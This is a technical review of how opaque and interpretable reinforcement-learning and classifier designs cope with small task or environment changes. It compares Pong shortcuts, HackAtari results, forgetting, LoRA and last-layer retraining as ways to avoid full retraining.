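# How far interpretable AI designs reduce retraining after small task or environment changes

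## Retraining, small changes and interpretable designs

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data, and that behaviour can depend on details of the training conditions. A system can fail after someone mounts a camera slightly lower or a game starts with its pieces in different places. Engineers usually respond by retraining the system. Interpretable designs may offer an alternative. If people can read how a system decides, they may be able to find the part that no longer fits and change only that part. How often this works, and whether it takes fewer resources than retraining, varies considerably between designs.

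A small change, in this context, is one that a competent person would handle with little or no new practice.

### A game-playing agent

*Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016) uses a game simple enough to show all the parts of such a system. The player is a plus sign that can move up, down, left or right on a board scattered with circles and crosses. The player gains a point for touching a cross and loses one for touching a circle, and the touched object disappears.

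A neural network can play this game. It takes in the screen as a long list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the results through further layers that do much the same. The last layer produces four numbers, one per move, and the player makes the move with the highest number. A network that takes a game screen as input can easily have a million weights. The policy is the part of a system that chooses an action from what it observes, which here is the entire calculation from screen to move.

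Training sets the weights. They start out random, and a training program changes them in small steps, each meant to improve the output slightly by some measure. In reinforcement learning the measure is reward, which the agent has to collect by trial and error because nobody supplies the correct move. One standard method, Q-learning, treats each of the four output numbers as an estimate of the total reward to come after that move. After every move the program corrects the estimate:

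$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the move, $r$ the reward that followed and $s'$ the next situation. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the estimates are stored in a table, the program changes only one entry. A deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of agent known for playing Atari games, computes its estimates from the weights of a neural network. Each correction changes many weights at once, and because the program uses the same weights for every screen, a correction for one situation can also alter the estimates for others.

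Anyone with access can print the network's million weights, but reading them does not show why the plus sign went left. The network is an opaque model because a person cannot follow its internal steps even with all its numbers.

Garnelo and colleagues then compared two versions of the game, one in which the objects always started in the same grid and one in which they started at random. DQN mastered the fixed version within a few hundred rounds of 100 moves, by which point every object it picked up was a cross. It did so by heading diagonally down the board, a shortcut that works in training but is not what the task is about, and that is useless when the objects start elsewhere. After training on the fixed board, DQN was tested on random ones, and about half the objects it picked up were crosses, which is chance. The researchers' own system, which turned the screen into a readable table of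 objects before choosing a move, picked up about 70% crosses on random boards after the same kind of training.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term "out-of-distribution failure" for this sort of breakdown, in which a system meets inputs, environments or tasks that it did not encounter in training. The 2016 comparison does not isolate this failure, because DQN also stayed near 50% when it trained on random boards from the start for 1,000 rounds. Its score therefore reflects both fragility and slow learning, and retraining it for 1,000 rounds would not have helped. On the fixed board, the opaque agent did better, 100% to 70%.

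### Four outcomes and what they cost

After a small change to its task or environment, a system may keep working. If it fails, engineers can edit it by directly changing a rule, concept, module or weight, without a new training run. They can also retrain part of it, often by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on new data. Or they can retrain the whole system from scratch.

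Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) set out a similar scale in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review of systems in which several agents learn together. The least demanding level is reuse with fixed weights and no data from the new task. Next is context conditioning, where the weights stay fixed but the policy receives extra information about the new task or partners as input. Fine-tuning is third and full retraining is last. They don't count full retraining as evidence that the original policy was adaptable. Their scale has no level for editing a policy by hand, presumably because the policies they review are mostly neural networks, which people have rarely been able to edit that way.

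The four outcomes draw on different budgets:

| Outcome | New data or interaction | Computing | Expert time | Renewed testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works unchanged | None | None | Almost none | A check that it really does still work |
| Someone edits it | None, or a few trial runs | Little | High: find the fault, write the change | The new case and the old ones |
| Part of it trains again | Some, from the changed task | Moderate | Choosing the part and the data | The new case and the old ones |
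| All of it trains again | The full amount | The full amount | Little diagnosis, but perhaps new tuning | Everything |

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of "the full amount". It reports how many actions various methods needed to reach an 80% success rate in small grid worlds. DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, needed 400,000 actions on a task with a key and a locked door, and 3.1 million on one that involves navigating four rooms. DQN had not reached 80% on either task after 10 million. A simulator can run this many actions quickly, but a physical robot taking one action a second would need four and a half days nonstop for the first task and about five weeks for the second.

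Full retraining is therefore unattractive, but it is still the default. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), a study of a network that steers a real tractor, starts from the usual premise that adapting a trained network to a new machine means retraining it. A policy that has to deal with other agents may need retraining for each new agent. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) therefore proposes estimating how an existing policy should shift when another agent's behaviour changes, instead of learning a new policy from scratch.

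The "expert time" column is also less stable than it used to be. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an AI coding agent wrote the policies as readable programs and later revised them, with no human involved. Such an edit takes computing time on a large language model instead of an engineer's afternoon, though it still needs testing.

### Interpretable, modular, explained afterwards

People often run three properties together here, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

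A system is interpretable by design if its builders made it so that people can read the steps that produce a decision. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey led by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, describe this as training under a constraint. Ordinary training looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average error on the data. Interpretable training adds a price for being hard to read:

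$$\min_{f} \; [\,E(f) + C\,R(f)\,]$$

Here $E(f)$ is the model's average error on the training examples, $R(f)$ is the penalty for being hard to read, and the constant $C$ sets how much accuracy the builder would give up for readability. For a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, the penalty might be the number of end points. The right penalty depends on the field. A short list of variables suits a medical score, but an image classifier that used only a few pixels would baffle most people.

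Explaining an opaque model after the fact adds a second method that describes the model but leaves it unchanged. Rudin and colleagues compare this to an estate agent pricing a house. An opaque agent gives only a price. An agent with a "saliency map", a common tool that highlights the parts of an input a network used, adds only that the price came from the roof and the back garden. An interpretable agent shows the comparable houses and works through the calculation. The difference matters a lot for repair, because highlighting the inputs a model used doesn't show anyone what to change in the model.

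A modular system consists of parts with defined inputs and outputs, so someone can replace one part without changing the others. Such a system need not be readable. One method that Hu and colleagues review uses a network with a shared body and a separate output module, or head, for each task. Engineers can add a head for a new task without overwriting the old skills, but the body and the heads are all ordinary neural networks that no one can read.

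The reverse case is a decision list, a set of rules that the system tries in order until one applies. The plus sign's policy might be:

1. If a circle is on the next square, step away from it.
2. Otherwise, if a cross is within three squares, step towards it.
3. Otherwise, move down.

This list is easy to read. Suppose the player runs into too many circles, so someone changes rule 1 to cover circles within two squares. Rule 2 is unchanged, but it no longer fires when a circle is two squares away, and the player starts walking past crosses it used to collect. The list is interpretable but not modular, because each rule's effect depends on all the rules above it.

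### Three tests

Whether a design saves retraining depends on three things: whether it breaks less after a small change, whether someone can find the fault when it does break, and whether they can fix that fault locally without causing unintended changes in behaviour.

For the first test, an experimenter has to hold nearly everything constant. Hu and colleagues give a usable protocol in which the experimenter states the condition the policy trained in and the condition it now faces, changes one assumption between them, says in advance what adaptation is allowed, and chooses the measure of failure. If the experimenter does not say what adaptation was allowed, a score of 90% after a change could come from a robust system or from one that had an unreported week of extra training.

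The second test is as much about people (or the programs that stand in for them) as about systems, because readable steps help only if someone reads them and draws the right conclusion. Rudin and colleagues point out a further problem with explanations added afterwards. When such an explanation looks wrong, the user cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is mistaken.

The third test needs two measurements, one on the changed task and one on everything the system could do before. Studies that report only the first cannot show that a repair was local.

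A design can fail after a small change but work well again once revised. The readable grid-world programs of Zhang and colleagues succeeded every time with the field of view they were written for. When the experimenters widened or narrowed that view, success fell to between 0 and 11%. The coding agent then revised each program once, without playing any more games, and success returned to 99–100%. Revision can also make a program worse. In one StarCraft battle where the experimenters gave the units a longer range of sight, the original program still won 98% of its games, while the revised version won 71%.

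### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The best-known argument for building interpretable systems comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A "black box" is a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or a trade secret. Rudin argues that for decisions with serious consequences, such as those in medicine or criminal justice, people should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. Explanations can mislead, and they lend authority to a model that may not deserve it.

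Rudin and colleagues argue that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. In their view, many problems have a large number of roughly equally good models, some of which are likely to be simple. Their standard example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It can require more than 130 inputs, and typing errors in those inputs have affected outcomes, yet it seems to be no more accurate than a tiny decision tree with a couple of variables. They also argue that when the data shift, users have to troubleshoot on the spot, which is much harder with a model they cannot read.

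This argument is mainly about the second test, finding the fault. It gives less reason to think that an interpretable model will break less often. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretable models can also be much harder to build, partly because finding the best small model can take a great deal of computation, and partly because experts may need several rounds to decide what "interpretable" should mean for their problem. Building a readable model therefore uses some of the expert time that it later saves on repairs.

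The accuracy claim is also best supported for tables of meaningful variables, such as age or number of past strokes. The survey acknowledges that neural networks have the advantage for images and sound, and its goal there is networks that are only partly interpretable. It also says there is no reason to expect an interpretable robotic surgeon to do worse than an opaque one. That is a bold extrapolation, since a robotic surgeon needs a policy, and the survey's claims about policies are far more cautious.

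In 2021, Rudin and colleagues knew of no general method for deep reinforcement learning that performed well and let people see what the agent was doing or why. They expected this to be difficult because an agent gathers its own data, its rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them, and each action changes the situations it will meet next. One approach they discuss wrote policies as short, readable programs. These programs carried over to unseen environments, but they did slightly worse than the neural networks they came from and could not work from raw images. The survey left open which constraints would produce a policy that is both readable and accurate, how to tell beforehand whether such a policy exists, and whether the agent's representation of its situation could be made simpler.

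Part of that gap has since closed. *BASIL* (2025) evolves compact sets of rules that match deep reinforcement learning on most of the control benchmarks tested. The programs of Zhang and colleagues beat a standard reinforcement-learning method on 15 of 16 tasks. In separate tests using recorded data, they fell behind on walking robots and dexterous hands, which require precise control. Those programs receive distances, speeds and the contents of grid squares as ready-made numbers, so success on these benchmarks does not show how a readable policy should get such quantities from a camera image.

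## Why small changes break opaque learned systems

Training improves a network's score regardless of how the network arrives at its answers. If two cues predict the right move equally well but only one is relevant to the task, the network may rely on either, or on a mixture. Relying on the irrelevant cue doesn't lower the score until the two cues predict different moves.

Further training is the usual remedy, but it can wipe out old skills or leave the network less able to learn.

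### A shortcut in Pong

In the Atari version of Pong, two paddles move up and down at opposite edges of the screen and hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls the right paddle and the game's program controls the left. A player scores a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 wins, so the agent's final margin lies between −21 and 21.

The opponent in Pong follows a simple program that moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, with a slight delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of more than 99% between the paddle's height and the ball's. They also noticed that the ball flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle a more dependable signal than the ball itself.

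An agent can therefore do well by tracking the paddle instead of the ball. A stripped-down policy shows why training does not prevent this. Suppose the agent sets the height $y$ of its own paddle from the ball's height $b$ and the opponent's height $e$:

$$y = w_b\,b + w_e\,e$$

The right answer is $y = b$. As long as the opponent follows the ball, $e$ is practically equal to $b$, so the policy works whenever $w_b + w_e = 1$. It could use weights of 1 and 0 and watch only the ball, or 0.2 and 0.8 and mostly copy the opponent, and the scores from ordinary games would look the same. If both weights start at zero, standard training gives them equal corrections and they end at 0.5 each. Now let the opponent stand still at height $e_0$. The agent's paddle misses the ball by

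$$y - b = w_e\,(e_0 - b)$$

The agent's paddle has no error when $w_e = 0$, but it ends up 32 pixels off when $w_e = 0.8$ and the ball is 40 pixels above or below the opponent.

Real agents fail in much the same way. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, their trained agents fell to the level of random play. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried a "lazy" opponent that freezes after each return until the agent has hit the ball back, which should make the game easier. But DQN's typical score fell from 19 to −15, and PPO's fell from 18 to −15. PPO is a popular method that adjusts the policy directly. Random play scores about −21, so the agents were still reaching a few balls.

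*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports the same shortcut in small networks trained on a rewritten version of Pong, with a penalty that thinned out their connections. These networks could still average a perfect score of 21. They received the ball's coordinates as numbers, so flicker cannot fully explain the shortcut.

Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) had described the general pattern in commercial systems in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They warned that when two inputs correlate strongly and one is more directly causal, many learning methods credit both equally or even pick the wrong one, which makes the system brittle if the correlation later changes. They recommend regularly evaluating a model with each input left out in turn, to find inputs it does not need. This is straightforward when the inputs are named columns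 in a table, but a network that plays from pixels has no separate input for the opponent, so someone must first suspect that it relies on the opponent before they can test for it.

### Why heat maps did not reveal it

Researchers had made saliency maps of Pong agents for years before anyone identified this shortcut. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) mapped an agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the area around the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Once the agent had played its winning shot, the map centred on the ball. The researchers reasonably concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent, but they attributed this to the game's predictability and did not identify the opponent's paddle as the cue.

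The maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for PPO and DQN agents were, if anything, more reassuring, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, roughly what a competent player would watch. But the same kinds of agent performed disastrously once the opponent was invisible.

These maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle affected the output, but they only gave locations, and the fault lay in how the network combined them. A good player also watches the opponent, to aim where it isn't, and this would highlight the same pixels as using the opponent to locate the ball. In the two-weight policy above, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would produce a map with the ball and the opponent equally bright. That map would look sensible, but against a motionless opponent the agent's paddle would land halfway between the ball and the opponent.

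Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut because their SCoBots agents choose moves with a decision tree over named quantities. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then hid the opponent and confirmed that the opaque agents also relied on its paddle.

### Every behaviour uses the same weights

A shortcut is not easy to remove from an opaque network, even when engineers know about it. They could train the Pong agent further against the lazy opponent, but this would change weights that the agent also uses in every other situation.

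Sculley and colleagues, writing about whole systems, call the general problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input shift, or someone adds or removes an input, the model may use all its other inputs differently. Changing the training settings or the selection of data can have the same effect. Even an improvement can do damage, because a model that has adapted to a badly calibrated input may fail when another team corrects the calibration.

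Inside a network the effect is more direct, and the simplest case fits in one line. Take a model that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. Suppose its output on case $x_1$ is too low by $\delta$. A standard training step adds $\alpha\,\delta\,x_1$ to the weights, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The output on some other case $x_2$ then changes by

$$\Delta f(x_2) = \alpha\,\delta\,(x_1 \cdot x_2)$$

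When training on one input changes a linear model's weights, the model's output for a second input stays the same only if the two inputs do not overlap, meaning that their dot product $x_1 \cdot x_2$ is zero. Inputs never overlap in a table that stores a separate estimate for each one, but two Pong screens share nearly all their pixels. The same reasoning applies to a deep network, with gradients (lists of how much each weight affects the output) in place of the inputs.

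The overlap is also the reason to use a network. A correction on one screen improves the response to thousands of similar screens that the agent has never seen. Engineers can't remove the overlap to get rid of side effects without losing this generalisation.

One workaround is to leave the old model unchanged and train a small second model to correct its output in the new situation. Sculley and colleagues warn against stacking these corrections. Each depends on the one beneath it, so eventually improving any single model can make the whole system worse. They prefer to give the original model extra inputs that distinguish the situations, or to build a separate model despite the extra work.

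### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

If the new training data contain only the new situation, training does not correct its side effects on old ones, so the error on $x_2$ grows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An agent that trains only against the lazy opponent could in principle get worse against the normal one, and engineers would not find out unless they tested it against both.

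*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) treats forgetting and "loss of plasticity" as separate obstacles for networks that keep learning. A network that has lost plasticity learns new things slowly or badly, whether or not it still remembers the old ones. This can happen in the many networks whose units output zero whenever their input is negative. If training makes a unit's input negative for every example, the corrections to its weights are also zero, so more training on similar data cannot make it active again.

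The best-known demonstration that deep networks can lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, comes from Dohare and colleagues, who published it in *Nature* in 2024. The preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that standard deep-learning methods lost plasticity severely over a series of thousands of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the reinforcement-learning methods DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, can also lose the ability to learn. Replacing the networks' units with a type that passes on both positive and negative inputs reduced the loss. However, new learning still interfered with old, so the agents could not make good use of their past experience.

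Linear models do not seem to lose plasticity, and *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks made only of linear layers do not either. But such networks can represent only linear relations, so they are unsuitable for most tasks that need a deep network.

For one small change, forgetting is probably a more pressing risk than loss of plasticity. A single round of further training can cause forgetting, whereas the ImageNet result comes from a very long run of tasks. Loss of plasticity matters more for a system that engineers expect to update repeatedly.

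### The HackAtari study

Pong could be an exception. Blüml and colleagues tested how common such failures are with HackAtari, a tool that alters Atari games while they run. The games' source code is proprietary, so the tool overwrites values in the console's memory. For example, it creates the lazy opponent by reading the ball's horizontal speed and resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value while the ball moves towards the agent. HackAtari offers more than 224 variations across more than 33 games.

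Most of the variations make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. This is the main strength of the design, because worse performance on a harder game may only reflect the added difficulty. An agent that does worse when all the cars in a road-crossing game have stopped probably never learned to cross the road in the intended way.

The main comparison covers 17 games. The paper's appendix lists 32 variations, though the paper gives the number as 30 in one place. Six of the agents play from pixels: DQN, three relatives of it (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. Most agents trained on 200 million frames of the original games, and none trained on a variation.

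People recruited online played 15 of the games and one variation of each. Of the 160 who completed the study, the researchers kept 128 after excluding those who had stopped playing or reported technical trouble. (They also mention 134 participants in the main text, without explaining the difference.) Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played its variation for 15.

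For every player the researchers calculated a relative change, after subtracting what random play would score:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

Here $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score of random play, on both the old and new versions of the game. A change of −100% means the player has dropped to the level of random play.

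People improved on 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation replaces two banks with police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which got a different maze. IMPALA held up best among the pixel agents, and it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. The raw scores for eight games give a sense of the sizes involved:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
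|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
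| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

It is unclear why IMPALA copes with the lazy Pong opponent when the others don't. Blüml and colleagues point to network architecture in one place and to IMPALA's training procedure in another. IMPALA's lower starting score is not enough to explain the difference, because C51 started even lower, at 5, and fell to −13.

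One of the ten large losses appears to be an artefact. In Bowling, IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, but the formula still gives a loss of more than half because the score from random play rose further, from 63 to 90. The other nine are clear collapses in performance, so the overall finding holds.

The comparison with people needs more care. Unlike the agents, the participants had 15 minutes to get used to each variation, and the example instructions in the appendix show that a screen told them what had changed ("All cars are stopped"). They also played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, and no comparison group replayed the original game. Practice may account for some of their improvement, but it is unlikely to explain the fivefold gains in Frostbite and Kangaroo. The participants were also beginners, and in Pong the agents fell from far above the average participant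 to only slightly below.

The failures also have different causes. In Pong, the agent clearly relied on a shortcut. In Boxing and Breakout, the network may have failed to recognise a red player or a red ball because it had never seen one. In Kangaroo, the fault is largely in the reward. The player is meant to climb to a captured baby kangaroo, but, as Delfosse and colleagues point out, punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. Without monkeys, they have nothing to punch and score zero. Training the same agent on more varied screens would not remove this fault.

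### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about the objects on the screen, such as their type and position. Colour changes hardly affected these agents. In Boxing, where making the player red cut pixel-based PPO's score from 99 to −1, the score of an agent that saw the screen through object masks fell from 94 to 80. Most gameplay changes still caused large losses. SCoBots, the agents with decision trees, lost the least, about 20% overall, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games that people also played.

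This is some evidence that a readable design breaks less often, but it does not isolate the effect of readability. SCoBots differ from pixel agents in their inputs, how they represent relations between objects, and how they choose actions, and any of these differences might explain the result.

A later experiment separates out one of these factors. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same type of network on 13 Atari games with two kinds of coordinates. One version received each object's position on the screen. The other received its position relative to a reference object, usually the player:

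$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{player}}$$

In the game Asterix, the screen coordinates of a cauldron five pixels to the player's right change with the player's position, so an agent using them has to learn the same response again for each location. In relative coordinates, the cauldron is always five to the right and zero up. On HackAtari variations, the agents with screen coordinates lost 30% of their score, while those with relative coordinates lost 4%. Relative coordinates also roughly doubled scores on the original games.

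Both versions used a transformer, an opaque network, so the gain in robustness came entirely from the choice of inputs, not from interpretability. A designer who wants fewer breakdowns may get a good part of the benefit by changing the inputs without making the policy interpretable, but this won't help anyone find the fault when the agent does break.

### How much training repairs

The HackAtari study measures only how much performance drops after a change. Blüml and colleagues gave the agents no chance to adapt, so a score of zero could come from a policy that needs ten more minutes of training or from one that has to be retrained from scratch. In the earlier paper that introduced the tool, *HackAtari* (2024), pixel-based PPO and C51 agents mastered the variations when trained on them. Full retraining therefore works, but the paper doesn't show how much less training would be enough.

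Full retraining has become very fast for games of this kind. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors. On a single processor, PPO can complete 100 million steps in under an hour from pixels, and in under 17 minutes from object descriptions. The trained agents, again tested without adaptation, again lost performance on most modified games, including simplified ones. The researchers caution that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy, so not every drop is a failure to generalise. With training this fast, an engineer would have to find and fix a fault by hand in less than an hour to save any time.

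*Physical Atari* (2026) reports on agents that learned six games through a robot for six hours and then moved to another robot of the same kind. Small differences between the two robots could badly hurt performance, and the agents had to keep learning on the new one.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) measures recovery by letting agents continue training after a change. When the experimenters reversed the sign of the rewards, all three agents ended with normalised scores close to 1. When they reversed the observations instead, two versions of an agent called Disco ended at 0.99 and 1.00, but A2C, an older standard method, reached only 0.33. In Breakout with reversed controls, Disco scored 9.8 before the switch and 8.8 at the end, recovering to about 89% of its earlier score, while A2C and PPO ended at 5.2 and 5.3. Recovery through continued training therefore depends heavily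 on both the change and the learning method.

The size of the first drop in performance after a change is a poor predictor of recovery. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) followed 20 models through 26 changes in 18 environments and found that similar initial drops could be followed by different recoveries over the next few tasks. Those agents adapt by revising stored records of their experience, so their recovery rates may not apply to networks that adapt by changing their weights.

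## Updating an opaque model without full retraining

After a small change, engineers rarely need to retrain a large opaque model from scratch. They can adjust some of its weights, or leave the weights alone and change its text input. An interpretable design meant to save retraining therefore has to take less work to update than an opaque model does with these methods.

The obvious way to reuse a trained model is to fine-tune all its weights, which is called full fine-tuning. This usually takes far less data than the original training, but for the largest models it still needs a lot of memory, and every updated copy is as big as the original.

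### Low-rank adaptation

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a smaller update, low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $B$ has 4096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the full matrix. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training changes only $A$ and $B$.

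At rank 1, $A$ is a single row $a$ and $B$ a single column $b$. For an input $x$, the update then adds

$$BAx = b\,(a \cdot x)$$

The row measures how strongly the input shows one pattern, and the column sets how the output shifts in response. A rank-8 update adds eight of these row-column pairs. Eight pairs can't replace everything the matrix does, but a small change in the task or environment may not require that. Hu, Shen and colleagues did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language the model had not been trained on.

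"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" reports tests of the method on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Training only 4.7 million added weights gave 73.4% accuracy at turning questions into database queries, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA scored 91.7% and full fine-tuning 89.5%. In one configuration, the file for an updated model shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training needed less than a third of the memory but was only about a quarter faster, because every example still has to pass through the whole model.

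Later comparisons have been slightly less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes earlier studies which reported that LoRA matched full fine-tuning, but which used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to score it. When researchers used separate data for these two steps and repeated each run 10 to 20 times, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

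The amount of data seems to explain much of the disagreement. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines, tested ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium data sets when it was applied to all layers and trained with steps about ten times larger than full fine-tuning used. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the added matrices could store. In reinforcement learning even rank 1 was enough, probably because a reward carries little information. If each attempt at a problem yields one bit, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 update had 3 million numbers to store them in.

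In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a model with 8 billion weights to 91% on a set of school maths problems while training only 13 numbers. Thirteen numbers can't hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had nearly all of the ability. It was a Qwen model. Thinking Machines avoided that family in its main maths experiments because the original training data are known to have improved Qwen's maths. The result is encouraging for small changes, since the old skills should mostly carry over, but it also means that the number of trained weights is a poor guide to how much behaviour will change.

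An update can also be too small to help. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) covers networks that stand in for physics simulations. Tuning 0.05% of the weights worked no better than training a new network from scratch. An add-on with 5% as many weights as the network had an error of 0.0412, close to the 0.0387 from full fine-tuning.

### Retraining the last layer

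LoRA spreads a small update over many layers. If the problem is that the model relies on a shortcut, retraining only the final layer may be enough. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed this for image and text classifiers.

One of their tests uses Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, so a network can score well by detecting water. When the background always matched during training, the network got only 38.4% right in its worst group (a group is one combination of bird and background). When the researchers put the same birds on plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was 94%, so the network could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

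The researchers therefore discarded the last layer, froze the rest, and trained a new last layer on a small set of examples with every group equally represented. The two-weight Pong policy from the previous section had the same fault. It had access to both heights, and only the weights on them were wrong.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
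| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

These averages weight each group by its share of the training data. The shortcut usually gives the right answer in that data, so some drop in the average is expected when a model stops using it. Retraining the last layer took minutes on one graphics processor, even with 1.2 million images.

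Retraining only the last layer fails if the network never learned the relevant feature. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photo of a car or truck, and the digit always predicted the right answer. A new last layer could not reliably identify the vehicle from the features the network had learned. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that in medical imaging the method can help the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

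Last-layer retraining also depends on having the right examples. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why the method had sometimes worked with data that nobody had deliberately balanced by group. They found that the gain came mainly from better balance between the groups, and that retraining on data as unbalanced as the original brought no improvement. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis, a subtle effect of how networks represent their training data. Some variants need no group labels because they give extra weight to examples that the model gets wrong, which indirectly balances the groups, but the data must still contain such examples. Ordinary games of Pong contain very few in which the opponent's paddle is far from the ball, so anyone retraining that agent's last layer must first think of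 altering the opponent to produce more.

### Matching the layers to the change

The best layer to tune depends on the type of change. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tuned one block of an image classifier at a time and froze the rest. Tuning the first block worked best for blurred or noisy images, a middle block for new kinds of object within a familiar category (such as different vegetables), and the last layer for shortcuts. In their opening experiment, they took a network trained on 50,000 clean images and tuned it on 1,000 corrupted ones. Tuning only the first block beat tuning the whole network by almost three percentage points.

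Tuning only some layers also beat tuning the whole model on less artificial data. A classifier for tissue images scored 86.2% on images from a new hospital, where the lighting differed. Tuning all the weights raised this to 92.3%, and tuning only the first layer raised it to 95.6%. On satellite photos of new regions, tuning the first layer raised the score only from 35.5% to 36.0%, while tuning everything raised it to 38.9% and tuning three late blocks raised it to 44.9%. With few examples, full fine-tuning can overwrite layers that were already right. The advantage of tuning fewer layers shrank when Lee and colleagues gave the model more examples, and in some tests when they used a different training algorithm.

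The choice of layers matters even more when nobody supplies correct answers. In another experiment, a program adjusted the model after each test image, using only the model's own predictions. Accuracy on corrupted photos fell from 46.5% to 1.8% when the program could change every layer and kept its changes, but rose to 49.0% when it could change only the first block.

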